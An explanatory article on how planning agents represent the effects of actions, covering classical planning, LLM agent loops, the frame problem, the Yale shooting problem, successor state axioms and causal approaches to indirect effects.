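# How AI agents represent the effects of actions and check planned actions

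## States, actions and plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can choose, in advance, actions that together achieve a goal. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes planning as combining a model for predicting what may happen if the agent performs certain actions with a search over the alternatives. Most of the vocabulary comes from classical planning, the simplest and most widely studied form. It also applies to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, although these agents seldom have a written description of what their actions do.

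### The planning task

A fluent is a fact about the world that actions can make true or false, such as "the report is in the archive folder". Facts that no action can change, such as the location of the loading docks in a planning problem about a harbour, are not fluents.

A state assigns true or false to every fluent at one moment. *Agent+P* (2025), a paper on agents that operate user interfaces, uses this definition, while *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) writes a state as the set of fluents that are true. The two are equivalent if every fluent missing from the set counts as false. With n fluents there are 2ⁿ possible states, so in all but the smallest problems a planner stores the starting state and computes others as it needs them, instead of listing them all.

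An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. An action model explicitly describes the preconditions and effects of every action an agent can take. People usually write these models as templates with parameters, such as "move file f from one folder to another", and the planner fills in particular objects. The goal is a condition on states that normally mentions only a few fluents, so many states can satisfy it.

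Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, put these pieces together in the standard way. A planning task is a tuple

⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

in which S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of states that satisfy the goal. The symbol γ (gamma) stands for the transition function: γ(s, a) is the state that results from performing action a in state s. The function is partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs of state and action. Those gaps encode the preconditions, since an action a is applicable in s exactly when γ has a value for the pair.

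A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It is executable if the first action is applicable in s₀ and each later action is applicable in the state that the previous action produces. It is valid if it is executable and the last state belongs to G. A task is solvable if it has a valid plan.

A plan that is valid according to an action model can still fail in the world if the model leaves out something that matters. A valid plan may also contain more actions than necessary. Ghallab and colleagues call a solution "optimal" only if it has the lowest total cost. If every action has the same cost, an optimal solution is one with the fewest actions.

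### Two files and a folder

Suppose a folder named "work" holds two files, "report" and "notes", and the user wants both in a folder named "archive", which does not exist yet. The agent can take two kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| make-folder(d) | There is no folder d | Folder d exists |
| move(f, from, to) | File f is in folder "from"; folder "to" exists; the two folders are different | File f is in folder "to"; file f is no longer in folder "from" |

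Six fluents describe this world: whether work exists, whether archive exists, and, for each file, whether it is in work and whether it is in archive. Initially, work exists and both report and notes are in work; the other three fluents are false. The goal includes only two fluents, that report is in archive and that notes is in archive. The following plan is valid.

1. make-folder(archive)
2. move(report, work, archive)
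3. move(notes, work, archive)

Swapping the two moves gives another valid plan. A sequence that starts with a move is not valid, because the move is not applicable until archive exists. If the agent stops after moving report, the sequence is executable but not valid, because notes is still in work.

Six fluents allow 64 states, many of them absurd, such as one in which report is in both folders. Ghallab and colleagues point out that a modeller need not forbid such states, because no sequence of actions leads to them as long as the initial state and the action descriptions are sensible. Here the agent can reach only five states: the initial one, and the four in which archive exists and each of the two files is in one of the two folders.

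Even in this task, the agent has to work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone, as any planning agent must. Moving report should not affect notes, but the description of the move does not mention notes. Getting a logical theory to supply the missing conclusion is known as the frame problem.

The agent also has to find a plan. Filling in the templates gives six specific actions, so there are 216 three-step sequences, of which only two are valid. With ten files, the shortest plan has eleven steps, and there are more than 500 trillion eleven-step sequences.

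Finally, the agent needs a way to tell whether a plan will work before running it and whether it worked afterwards. A validator, a program that checks plans mechanically, can determine whether a plan is valid according to the model, but not whether the model matches the file system.

### Computing forwards and backwards

Progression computes the state that results from an action. Write a state as the set of its true fluents, and divide the effects of an action a into the fluents it adds (makes true) and those it deletes (makes false). If a is applicable in s, then

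γ(s, a) = (s − deletes(a)) ∪ adds(a)

and every fluent that the action neither adds nor deletes carries over unchanged. Take the initial state {work exists, report in work, notes in work} and the action make-folder(archive). Its precondition holds, because "archive exists" is not in the set. The action deletes nothing and adds one fluent, so the new state is {work exists, archive exists, report in work, notes in work}. A planner that works forwards repeats this step until it arrives at a state that satisfies the goal.

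Regression works backward from a condition that must hold after an action to what must hold before it. This consists of the action's preconditions plus any part of the condition that the action does not itself bring about. Suppose the goal is {report in archive, notes in archive} and the last action is move(notes, work, archive). That action puts notes in archive, so {notes in work, archive exists, report in archive} must hold beforehand. The action move(notes, archive, work) cannot come last because it would undo half of the goal, and Ghallab and colleagues leave regression undefined in such cases.

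Regression produces a condition, which can be much smaller than a state. If work held a hundred other files, a state would have to record the location of each, but the regressed condition would mention none of them. Regressing the goal through all three steps of the plan yields {archive does not exist, report in work, notes in work}. The initial state satisfies this condition, so regression also confirms that the plan is valid.

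### What classical planning takes for granted

Both computations rest on assumptions about the environment, which Ghallab and colleagues set out in full:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and it changes only when the agent acts. This excludes other actors and outside events.
- Actions are deterministic. The outcome depends only on the action and the current state, and the agent can predict it with certainty.
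- The agent always knows the current state.
- There is no explicit time and no overlap between actions, only a sequence of states and actions.

The assumption of a known state partly follows from the others. An agent that knows the initial state and remembers exactly which actions it has performed can work out every later state if its actions are deterministic and nothing else interferes.

Few real environments, if any, meet all of these conditions, as the same authors concede. They defend classical models because these are much easier to build and use than the alternatives, and because the resulting errors may be acceptable if they are infrequent and do little harm. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) lists what can go wrong when a service robot is sent to fetch an object. The gripper may slip on the doorknob, the door may be locked, or a navigation error may take the robot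 to the wrong room. The robot may not know where the object is. Somebody may even place the object on the robot, making the pick-up action unnecessary. Similarly, in the file example, the disk may be full, the agent may lack permission to create a folder, or a colleague may rename report just after archive appears.

Part of the gap is deliberate. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish descriptive models, which specify when an action is feasible and what effects it may have, from operational models, which specify how to perform it. For example, "open the door" is a single action in classical planning, but a robot that carries it out has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull, while monitoring the movement. Similarly, move(report, work, archive) stands for a command and the operating-system calls it makes. A planner would run very slowly if it had to consider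 all of this detail for every candidate sequence, so the descriptive model omits it, along with most of the ways the steps can fail.

### Agents built on language models

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions, such as tool calls or shell commands, and receives their results. The model itself only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the other component, the harness, is ordinary code that builds the prompt, calls external tools, manages state and keeps the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing running without human guidance.

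In each round the model generates some text. If the text contains a tool call, the harness executes the call and adds the output, called the observation, to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer conversation. The loop ends when the model replies to the user without making another call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software-development agent, as this kind of loop and says that all AI agents work this way. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. If the conversation is the agent's only record of what it has done, dropping the early part to stay within this limit removes the perfect memory the agent needs to work out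 the current state when planning.

If asked to archive the two files, such an agent might list the contents of the work folder, find the two names in the output, create the archive folder, and only then decide on the moves. The system usually has no explicit action model. Each tool comes with a name, parameters and perhaps a short description. Any other information the agent has about the effects of creating a folder is in the model's trained weights, in a form that no validator can read.

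An agent does not need a complete plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define an agent as a system that maps its interaction history, the record of its calls to the environment and the resulting observations, to its next action. They class a system that reasons at length and then returns a finished plan as an offline planner, because running the model internally, however many times, adds nothing to that history.

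An LLM agent working on a user's real files cannot rely on any of the main classical assumptions. It starts from a request in ordinary language and must use its tools to find out which files and folders exist. Its commands can fail or time out. The user, background programs and sometimes other agents change the same files while it works.

### Acting and inspecting

Creating a folder changes the file system, whereas listing a folder's contents only gives information about it. Researchers call actions that change the world ontic and actions that only inspect it epistemic. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since opening an e-mail to read it may also mark it as read.

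An inspection leaves the state unchanged, written γ(s, a) = s in the notation of the planning task. Under the classical assumptions, inspecting is pointless because the agent already knows the state, and no shortest plan contains a step that changes nothing. Inspection becomes useful when the agent is unsure about something. Ghallab and colleagues discuss planners that include actions to gather facts unknown at the outset and postpone the part of the plan that depends on those facts until they are known. For the two files, that could mean checking whether archive exists before deciding whether to create it.

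Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how often LLM agents check the current state before acting. They ran four models in simulated environments with separate tools for inspecting and for changing the state. They warned the agents that a single inapplicable action would end the episode and advised them to query the state when unsure. Only 7.3% of the agents' actions came after a fresh query of the current state. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted, it never queried the state.

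Because these environments were deterministic and fully described, a careful agent could have tracked the state without querying it, so skipping a query was not in itself a mistake. But most of the failed episodes ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold, which a query would have revealed. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper variant of each. All four are old by late 2026 standards, and the researchers deliberately chose models not trained for long reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents check.

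## The frame problem in logic and how it was solved

Progression starts from a complete list of what is true, and its formula includes an instruction to carry every unmentioned fluent into the next state. A logical theory contains no such instruction. It is a set of statements, and a conclusion follows from them only if it holds in every possible world where they are all true. Agent designers like logic because it works with partial knowledge, so an agent can reason about notes without knowing what else the work folder contains. But according to Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, the frame problem has straightforward solutions only where an agent can have complete information about the state of the world.

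### Situations and effect axioms

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, while developing the situation calculus, a way of describing change in ordinary first-order logic. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant and wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. Later authors usually drop the person and write do(a, s). Many also think of a situation as a history. Raymond Reiter, in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1997), identified it with a finite sequence of actions. On that reading, moving report to archive and back produces a new situation, although the state is the same as before.

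Each fluent takes a situation as its last argument. In(notes, work, S₀) means that notes is in work in the initial situation S₀. The plan for archiving the two files passes through three more situations:

S₁ = do(make-folder(archive), S₀)
S₂ = do(move(report, work, archive), S₁)
S₃ = do(move(notes, work, archive), S₂)

Effect axioms describe what the actions change. In the formulas below, → means "implies", ¬ means "not", and the lowercase letters stand for any file, folder or situation.

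1. Exists(d, do(make-folder(d), s))
2. In(f, y, do(move(f, x, y), s))
3. x ≠ y → ¬In(f, x, do(move(f, x, y), s))

Separate axioms state the preconditions of actions using Poss(a, s), which means that action a is possible in situation s. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) accordingly distinguishes projection, which determines what would be true after a sequence of actions, from the legality task, which determines whether an agent could perform the sequence.

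The three effect axioms do not determine whether notes is still in work in S₂, after the agent has moved report. All three would be true even in a world where moving a file out of a folder destroys everything else in that folder. In that world, report leaves work and arrives in archive, as the axioms require, but notes no longer exists. In(notes, work, S₂) therefore does not follow from the axioms, and neither does its negation.

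This makes it impossible to prove that the plan works. The third step requires notes to be in work, which does not follow from the axioms. The axioms don't even imply that the second step is possible, because none of them rules out that creating archive removes report from work.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the same obstacle with a plan to telephone someone by looking up the number and dialling it. They wrote down premises about telephone books, telephones and people who are at home, but could not derive that the two people would end up in conversation. The premises did not imply that the caller would still have a telephone after consulting the book, or that the other person would still be at home. They repaired the proof by adding both facts to the axiom about looking up numbers, and called the additions "quite ad hoc".

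### Counting what does not change

Statements of this kind are frame axioms. The one that settles the question about notes is

In(g, z, s) ∧ (g ≠ f ∨ z ≠ x) → In(g, z, do(move(f, x, y), s))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A file stays in its folder if the agent moves some other file, or moves the same file out of some other folder. A companion axiom is necessary for files that are not in a folder and stay out of it. Moving files also leaves existing folders in existence and missing folders missing, and creating a folder needs four frame axioms of its own. That makes eight, against three effect axioms. Brachman and Levesque put the general number at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, with one axiom for a fluent that stays true and another for a fluent that stays false.

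McCarthy and Hayes counted one condition for each pair of action and fluent, which gives mn conditions for n actions and m fluents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the number as "almost MN", because in a few pairs the action does change the fluent. In the file example, six actions and six fluents make 36 pairs. The two actions that create a folder affect one fluent each and the four moves affect two each, which leaves 26 pairs in which nothing changes. With a hundred files, there would be 202 actions and 202 fluents, and nothing would change in 40,402 of the 40,804 pairs.

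Variables shorten the list, since one axiom can cover every file, but the list still grows with the number of kinds of action and fluent. A modest model of a file system, with 20 kinds of action such as renaming and copying and 20 fluents such as ownership and permissions, would need about 800 frame axioms. Anyone who added a new kind of action would have to go through all 20 fluents again, and if they missed one, some obvious conclusion would not follow from the theory.

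Frame axioms can also be false. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, observed that in the telephone example, a person's possessions are not guaranteed to stay put during a search through the phone book, because somebody else may take them. Similarly, the axiom that notes stays in work while the agent moves report is wrong if a colleague can move notes at that moment.

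McCarthy and Hayes suggested two solutions to the frame problem. The first was to treat an action like an assignment statement in a programming language, which changes the variables it names and leaves all the others unchanged. Planning languages did something similar with their add and delete lists. The second was to let a theory contain sentences about what *normally* happens. This idea dominated research on the problem in the 1980s, although McCarthy and Hayes had described it as very tentative and possibly useless.

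### Assuming by default that nothing changes

People seem to rely on a general rule that an action leaves a fact alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement to a theory can add conclusions but never remove any. The law of inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions, so a reasoner who learns of a new exception must be able to withdraw a conclusion, which non-monotonic logics allow.

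Reiter proposed default logic in 1980. It adds rules of the form "if A is known, and B is consistent with everything else, conclude C". Lifschitz explains in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Reiter's frame default lets a reasoner conclude that a property persists through an action whenever that conclusion contradicts nothing.

John McCarthy's alternative used a predicate for abnormality. Adapted to the notation above, with p standing for any fluent, his axiom is

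Holds(p, s) ∧ ¬Ab(p, a, s) → Holds(p, do(a, s))

A fact persists through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. This rule is not enough alone, since someone would still have to state that thousands of combinations of fact, action and situation are not abnormal. McCarthy therefore added circumscription, which makes a predicate true of as few things as possible. A model is a possible world that satisfies the axioms. It is minimal if no other model that agrees with it on all other predicates has a proper subset of its abnormalities. The theory's conclusions under circumscription are the statements that hold in every minimal model. The hope was that the minimal models would be exactly those in which nothing changes without a reason.

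### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested that hope on a deliberately tiny example. A person is alive in the initial situation S₀. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person. Apart from the persistence axiom, the theory has three axioms:

- The person is alive in S₀.
- After loading, the gun is loaded.
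- If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, and being alive is abnormal with respect to shooting.

No axiom attributes any effect to waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. That happens in one minimal model, but there is another in which it doesn't.

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S₁, after loading | Alive; gun loaded | Alive; gun loaded |
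| S₂, after waiting | Alive; gun loaded | Alive; gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only abnormality | Being alive, with respect to shooting | Being loaded, with respect to waiting |

One can build the intended model by starting at S₀ and working forwards, assuming at each point that things are normal if the axioms allow it. The person stays alive through the loading, and during the wait the person stays alive and the gun stays loaded. Because the gun is still loaded when the shot comes, the third axiom forces an abnormality, and the person dies.

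Working backwards from the shot produces the unintended model. If being alive is normal with respect to the shot, the third axiom implies that the gun was not loaded in S₂. But the gun was loaded in S₁, so it must have stopped being loaded during the wait. This is the only abnormality in the model, and the person survives.

Both models satisfy every axiom, and each contains exactly one abnormality along this sequence. Every model must contain at least one, because the gun either becomes unloaded during the wait, which is abnormal, or stays loaded, which makes the shooting abnormal. Neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's, so circumscription gives no reason to prefer either model. The theory still entails that the person is alive in S₁ and S₂ and that the gun is loaded in S₁, but it doesn't determine whether the person is alive or dead in S₃.

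The same problem can arise with files. Suppose that a move command does nothing if its destination is missing, and that an agent creates archive, waits, and then moves report from work to archive. The existence of archive corresponds to the gun being loaded, and report's presence in work corresponds to the person being alive. In the unintended minimal model, archive vanishes during the wait, so report stays in work. Minimisation gives this disappearance the same weight as the move it replaces, even though the move has a known cause and the disappearance has none.

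Hanks and McDermott obtained the same pair of outcomes in default logic and in a non-monotonic logic McDermott had helped develop, and again when they replaced the situation calculus with a different representation of time. Logicians already knew that two conflicting defaults could produce rival sets of conclusions, but here a single default produced them, depending on which moment the reasoner applied it to first.

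The example needs a preference for models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic around this idea, and Vladimir Lifschitz devised a version of circumscription that could favour earlier normality. Hanks and McDermott thought neither repair adequately defended non-monotonic logic in general. They argued that the right answer came mainly from the preference for late abnormalities, which somebody who already knew that answer had to supply. They added that the preference could be wrong in a richer setting, since if several years passed between loading and shooting, one might reasonably suppose that the gun was no longer loaded.

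Hanks and McDermott's result was less damaging to Reiter's original proposal than most people thought at the time. Lifschitz points out that their version in default logic minimised abnormality and never used the frame default itself. In 1987 researchers discovered that rules in the programming language Prolog closely resemble Reiter's defaults. This eventually led to answer set solvers, programs that can reason with the frame default automatically.

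In that setting, the programmer blocks the second outcome by writing effects as one-way rules instead of implications. An implication can also be used in reverse. From "if archive exists, the move takes report out of work" and "report is still in work", one can infer that archive did not exist. A one-way rule does not allow that inference, so nothing supports the conclusion that archive has vanished, and the default assumption that it persists holds.

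### Listing the causes of change

Another group of researchers stayed with classical logic. Andrew Haas proposed in 1987 that a theory should list the actions that can cause each kind of change, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged. Schubert developed the idea and called these statements explanation closure axioms, because they limit the possible explanations for a change to the ones listed. In his example, if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it. If the robot walks across the room while holding a box, it still holds the box afterward, because walking is neither putting down nor dropping.

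These axioms are more compact than frame axioms because few actions change any given fluent, while each action leaves many fluents unchanged. Schubert argued that in a simple world, with one action at a time and fully stated effects, their total length is of the same order as the effect axioms' total length. Adding them is roughly equivalent to changing each "if" in the effect axioms to "if and only if".

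They also work better when there are other agents. In a room with a man, a robot and a cat, the colour of the doormat could change only if the man or the robot painted or dyed it. If neither did, it is still the same colour, whatever else they did. In the file example, if a complete record of everyone's commands contains no move of notes, then notes has not moved, and we can conclude this without axioms saying that particular commands don't move it.

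Schubert claimed that explanation closure has a further advantage over minimising change. Suppose that a robot drops a cup, that fragile things break when dropped, and that nobody knows whether the cup is fragile. Minimising change leads to the unwarranted conclusion that the cup did not break and therefore was not fragile. Explanation closure leaves both questions open. If the cup did break, explanation closure also supports the inference that the robot dropped it, assuming that cups can break in no other way.

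### Reiter's successor state axiom

Reiter's 1991 solution combined this idea with Edwin Pednault's systematic method for generating frame axioms from effect axioms. Brachman and Levesque give the derivation in general form. For the fluent In(f, d), it goes as follows.

First, rewrite the effect axioms so that they apply to an arbitrary action a. The symbol ∃ means "there is some".

(1) ∃x [a = move(f, x, d)] → In(f, d, do(a, s))

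(2) ∃y [a = move(f, d, y) ∧ y ≠ d] → ¬In(f, d, do(a, s))

Moving f into d puts it there, and moving f from d to a different folder takes it away.

Next, assume that (1) and (2) cover all the ways in which this fluent can change. This is the completeness assumption, and it gives two explanation closure axioms:

(3) ¬In(f, d, s) ∧ In(f, d, do(a, s)) → ∃x [a = move(f, x, d)]

(4) In(f, d, s) ∧ ¬In(f, d, do(a, s)) → ∃y [a = move(f, d, y) ∧ y ≠ d]

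If f was not in d before an action but is afterwards, the action must have moved it there, and if f was in d but no longer is, the action must have moved it out. The contrapositives of these statements are frame axioms. For example, if f was in d and the action did not move it out, f is still in d.

Two further conditions are necessary. No action may make the fluent both true and false at once, which the clause y ≠ d ensures. And different action terms must denote different actions, so that a move is never the same thing as a folder creation, and two moves are the same only if they have the same file, origin and destination. The four formulas are then together equivalent to one, where ≡ means "if and only if":

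In(f, d, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃x [a = move(f, x, d)] ∨ (In(f, d, s) ∧ ¬∃y [a = move(f, d, y) ∧ y ≠ d])

This is the successor state axiom for In. A file is in a folder after an action if and only if the action moved it there, or it was there already and the action did not move it out. The equivalence holds in every case. Both sides are true if the action moves f into d and false if it moves f out of d. If it does neither, (3) and (4) rule out any change, and the right-hand side reduces to the old value, In(f, d, s).

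The successor state axiom for folders is shorter, since neither kind of action removes a folder:

Exists(d, do(a, s)) ≡ a = make-folder(d) ∨ Exists(d, s)

We can now answer the original question by substituting notes for f, work for d and move(report, work, archive) for a in the axiom. The action did not move notes, because notes and report are different files, so notes is in work in S₂ exactly if it was in work in S₁. Applying the axiom again to make-folder(archive) shows that notes was in work in S₁ exactly if it was in work in S₀. It was, so notes is still in work in S₂. This is regression carried out in logic. We replace a statement about a later situation with an equivalent one about an earlier situation until only S₀ is left.

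The proof assumes that "notes" and "report" name different files. This assumption can fail on a real file system, where two names can refer to the same file.

### What it costs and when it fails

The complete theory has one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, plus the axioms that distinguish the actions. For the model with 20 kinds of action and 20 kinds of fluent, 40 axioms replace about 800 frame axioms and all the effect axioms. Distinguishing the 20 kinds of action takes another 190 inequalities, one for each pair, but a program can handle them all by comparing names. Brachman and Levesque add that the new axioms are not enormously long. The length of a successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, so the method remains compact as long as that number is small.

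Reiter called his paper "a simple solution (sometimes)". The derivation requires deterministic actions, since each axiom fixes a single truth value for the next situation. It also requires a complete list of causes, which is awkward to write when some changes follow from others through general laws. For example, moving a folder also moves the files in it, and whoever writes the theory has to trace every such consequence and add it to the right axiom. Schubert's version has a similar limit, because he could offer no uniform method for deciding which agents can affect which fluents in a given setting.

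If the completeness assumption is false, the theory is worse than the effect axioms alone, because it can prove false conclusions. Suppose a clean-up program deletes notes while the agent is moving report. The effect axioms alone don't determine where notes is, but the successor state axiom implies that notes is still in work.

### Few axioms, many inferences

Thielscher distinguishes two frame problems. The representational problem is the effort of specifying what actions do not change, and successor state axioms solve it. The inferential problem is the effort of computing what has not changed. This problem remains because a reasoner must apply an axiom at every intermediate situation to carry each relevant fact forward.

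To prove that the eleven-step plan for archiving ten files succeeds, a reasoner must make 109 separate inferences that something stayed the same. To show that the tenth file is still in work before it is moved, the reasoner must infer that it stayed there when archive was created and again during each of the nine earlier moves. The reasoner must also show that each file already moved to archive stays there until the end, and that archive continues to exist. In general, n files take n² + n − 1 such inferences, so a hundred files take 10,099, although the plan has only 101 steps.

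Most planning programs avoid this work by updating only the parts of a stored description that an action changes, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. Schubert showed that explanation closure can justify this strategy, which many people regarded as a programming trick outside ordinary logic. If the stored description shows no change to a fluent since its value was last recorded, and the axioms list everything that could have changed it, the program can soundly conclude that the old value still holds.

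### The fluent calculus

Thielscher's own approach builds the same economy into the logic. The fluent calculus, which Steffen Hölldobler and Josef Schneeberger originated in 1990, treats a whole state as a single object, made by joining fluents with the symbol ∘. A variable z can stand for everything the agent does not know about. After the creation of archive, an agent might have this description:

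State(S₁) = In(report, work) ∘ In(notes, work) ∘ Exists(archive) ∘ z

A state update axiom specifies the difference between two successive states. For a move whose file is in x and not yet in y, it is

State(do(move(f, x, y), s)) ∘ In(f, x) = State(s) ∘ In(f, y)

The new state together with the fluent that became false equals the old state together with the fluent that became true. Putting in the description of S₁, and assuming that z does not already place report in archive, gives

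State(S₂) = In(report, archive) ∘ In(notes, work) ∘ Exists(archive) ∘ z

One application carried over the location of notes, the existence of archive and all the unknown facts in z, without a separate inference about any of them. The equation works as a subtraction only if a state contains each fluent at most once.

Thielscher gave a mechanical procedure for deriving state update axioms from ordinary effect axioms, and proved that the result is essentially equivalent to Reiter's axioms. However, an action with many conditional effects needs an axiom for each combination of conditions, so the number of axioms can grow exponentially. Reasoning about equality between states also takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if many facts have to survive many steps. Some actions have an unlimited number of effects. Thielscher's example is a bomb that destroys everything nearby, and deleting a folder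 and all its contents is similar. The calculus can describe such an action concisely, but it does not solve the inferential problem for that step.

### The event calculus

A different representation, the event calculus, starts from a timeline. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed it in 1986, according to the "References and Further Reading" section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. The calculus has axioms that specify which events initiate a fluent, making it true, and which terminate it, making it false. Under a general persistence rule, a fluent holds at time t if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it.

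Suppose an agent creates archive at 9:00, moves report at 9:01 and moves notes at 9:02. Archive exists at 9:02 because the event at 9:00 initiated its existence and nothing has terminated it since. The rule covers the whole interval, so a program doesn't need to carry the fact through each event in turn, but it still has to check that none of the intervening events terminated archive's existence.

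The reasoning is non-monotonic because it assumes that any event missing from the record did not happen. If the agent later learns that a colleague deleted archive at 9:01, it withdraws the conclusion. This assumption is about which events occurred, whereas the abnormality theory that failed on the Yale example minimised changes. When the assumption is applied to that example, the gun is still loaded when the shot comes, because the only recorded events are loading, waiting and shooting, and there is no rule that waiting unloads a gun.

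In *A Unifying Action Calculus*, Thielscher contrasts the linear time of the event calculus with the branching time of the situation calculus. In the situation calculus, each possible action a leads from situation s to a different situation, do(a, s), which suits a planner comparing alternatives. Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that the basic version cannot express when an action occurs, how long it takes, or that it has actually occurred. The event calculus suits a log of past events more naturally.

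### How far the problem is solved

The technical frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described, is how to write down the effects of actions in logic without also writing down all the non-effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem "more-or-less solved" and no longer a serious obstacle, even for researchers who work strictly within logic. Philosophers also ask a wider question, how a reasoner can tell which of its beliefs an action might bear on, and that question is still in dispute.

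A full solution must also handle actions that overlap in time, actions with uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Researchers have extended the basic methods in these directions. For example, Schubert's approach covers some concurrent actions, and Thielscher's state update axioms can list alternative outcomes, such as heads or tails in a coin toss. These extensions make the theories harder to write and reason with, and somebody must still specify correctly what can change each fluent.

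## Indirect effects, unlisted preconditions and relevance

A successor state axiom is correct only if it covers everything that can change the fluent. This is hard because actions have indirect effects, which follow from other facts about the world and not from the action's description. Working out these effects is the ramification problem. Actions can also fail because of obstacles that nobody listed among their preconditions, and allowing for such obstacles is the qualification problem. Some philosophers think a deeper problem underlies both, which is how an agent can tell which facts are relevant to what it is doing.

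### Moving a folder moves its files

Suppose report is already in archive and the agent can also move whole folders. It moves archive into a folder named "backup". The description of this action lists one new fact, that archive is in backup, but the move also puts report and everything else in archive under backup.

Adding such consequences by hand would mean revising the descriptions of copying, restoring and deleting folders too, each time the author thought of another dependency. It seems better to state the general law once, as a state constraint, which is a formula that is true in every possible state:

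In(report, archive) ∧ In(archive, backup) → Under(report, backup)

Before the move, report is in archive, archive is not in backup, and report is not under backup. The move makes the second condition of the constraint true. If everything else stayed the same, the constraint would be false, so at least one more fluent has to change. There are two ways to satisfy the constraint with just one more change.

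| | Report in archive | Archive in backup | Report under backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | True | False | False |
| Intended result | True | True | True |
| Unintended result | False | True | False |

In the unintended result, report leaves archive while the folder is moving. Both results satisfy the constraint, and both change one fluent besides the one in the action's description, so a preference for minimal change cannot decide between them. On a third reading, the constraint makes the move impossible. *Causal Theories of Action and Change* describes a state constraint as a proposition that rules out certain states, but ruling out a state does not determine which fact changes.

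One repair is to sort the fluents into two classes and prefer changes in the second. Putting "report is under backup" in the second class gives the right answer here. But the same fluent may have to persist in one case and change in another. If a clean-up program empties any folder that arrives in backup, then "report is in archive" is the fact that should change.

### Causal rules

In the mid-1990s several researchers concluded that the missing information was the direction of causation. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, used statements such as that a switch being up causes a lamp to be on. Lin's predicate Caused(p, v, s) is true if something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The law about folders becomes

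In(f, d, s) ∧ In(d, e, s) → Caused(Under(f, e), true, s)

Under the theory's two remaining general principles, a fluent has whatever value something causes it to have and otherwise keeps its old value. Circumscription then ensures that the only causes are those in the rules. After the move, report is in archive and archive is in backup, which causes report to be under backup. No rule causes report to leave archive, so it stays there, and the theory excludes the unintended result.

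Lin also applied the idea to a suitcase with two latches, which opens when both are up. Grünwald objected that it is unclear what must happen in the real world for a fluent's value to count as "caused". For example, both latches stay up while the suitcase stands open, and people could disagree about whether they are still causing anything. The logic works either way, but the modeller has to settle such questions when writing the rules.

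McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, defined the possible next states directly. Their condition ensures that change is minimal and also that every change has a cause. Write a state as a full list of what is true and what is false. Let S be the old state, E the direct effects of the action, and S′ a candidate for the next state. The candidate is acceptable if

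S′ = C((S ∩ S′) ∪ E)

where S ∩ S′ contains the facts that are the same in both states and C adds everything that follows by using the causal laws in one direction only. In other words, persistence, direct effects and causal laws must together account for every fact in the new state, without contradiction.

The intended result passes this test. The only fact it shares with the old state is that report is in archive. Applying the law to this fact and the direct effect, that archive is in backup, gives the remaining fact, that report is under backup. The unintended result also shares one fact with the old state, that report is not under backup. It fails the test because the law cannot be applied in reverse to conclude that report has left archive. The one-way rules avoid the unwanted outcome of the Yale shooting problem for the same reason.

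Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, instead used directed relations in which one effect causes another. In the folder example, archive's arrival in backup causes report to be under backup if report is in archive. A reasoner first computes the direct effects, which may violate a constraint, and then applies these relations one at a time until the state satisfies all the constraints. This method can represent consequences that minimal change would exclude. Suppose one program records every file that appears under backup and another immediately deletes large files from backup. A large file's record remains after the file is deleted, but looking for the smallest difference between the first and last states would not predict that record.

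Causal rules also have limits. In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak examined the main approaches that attach causation to fluents and found that they all fail for actions whose effects are both uncertain and indirect. They proposed attaching the causal information to actions instead. All of these approaches, including theirs, require someone to know the dependencies and write them down.

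### Indirect effects as logical consequences

Many indirect effects are matters of definition. For example, "report is under backup" describes which folders contain which. Planning languages can treat such facts as derived predicates. A program computes these from other facts, and no action changes them directly.

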